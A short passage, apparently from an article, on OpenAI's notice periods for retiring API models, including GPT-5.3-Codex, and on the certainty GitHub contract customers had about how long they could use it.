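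OpenAI can shorten the notice it gives API customers if safety or compliance requires it, and those customers had no fixed date to plan around until October. The minimum notice is three months for Codex models and six for general-purpose models, although OpenAI gave six months for GPT-5.3-Codex. GitHub's contract customers had the most certainty, because they knew by March that they could rely on the model until the following February.
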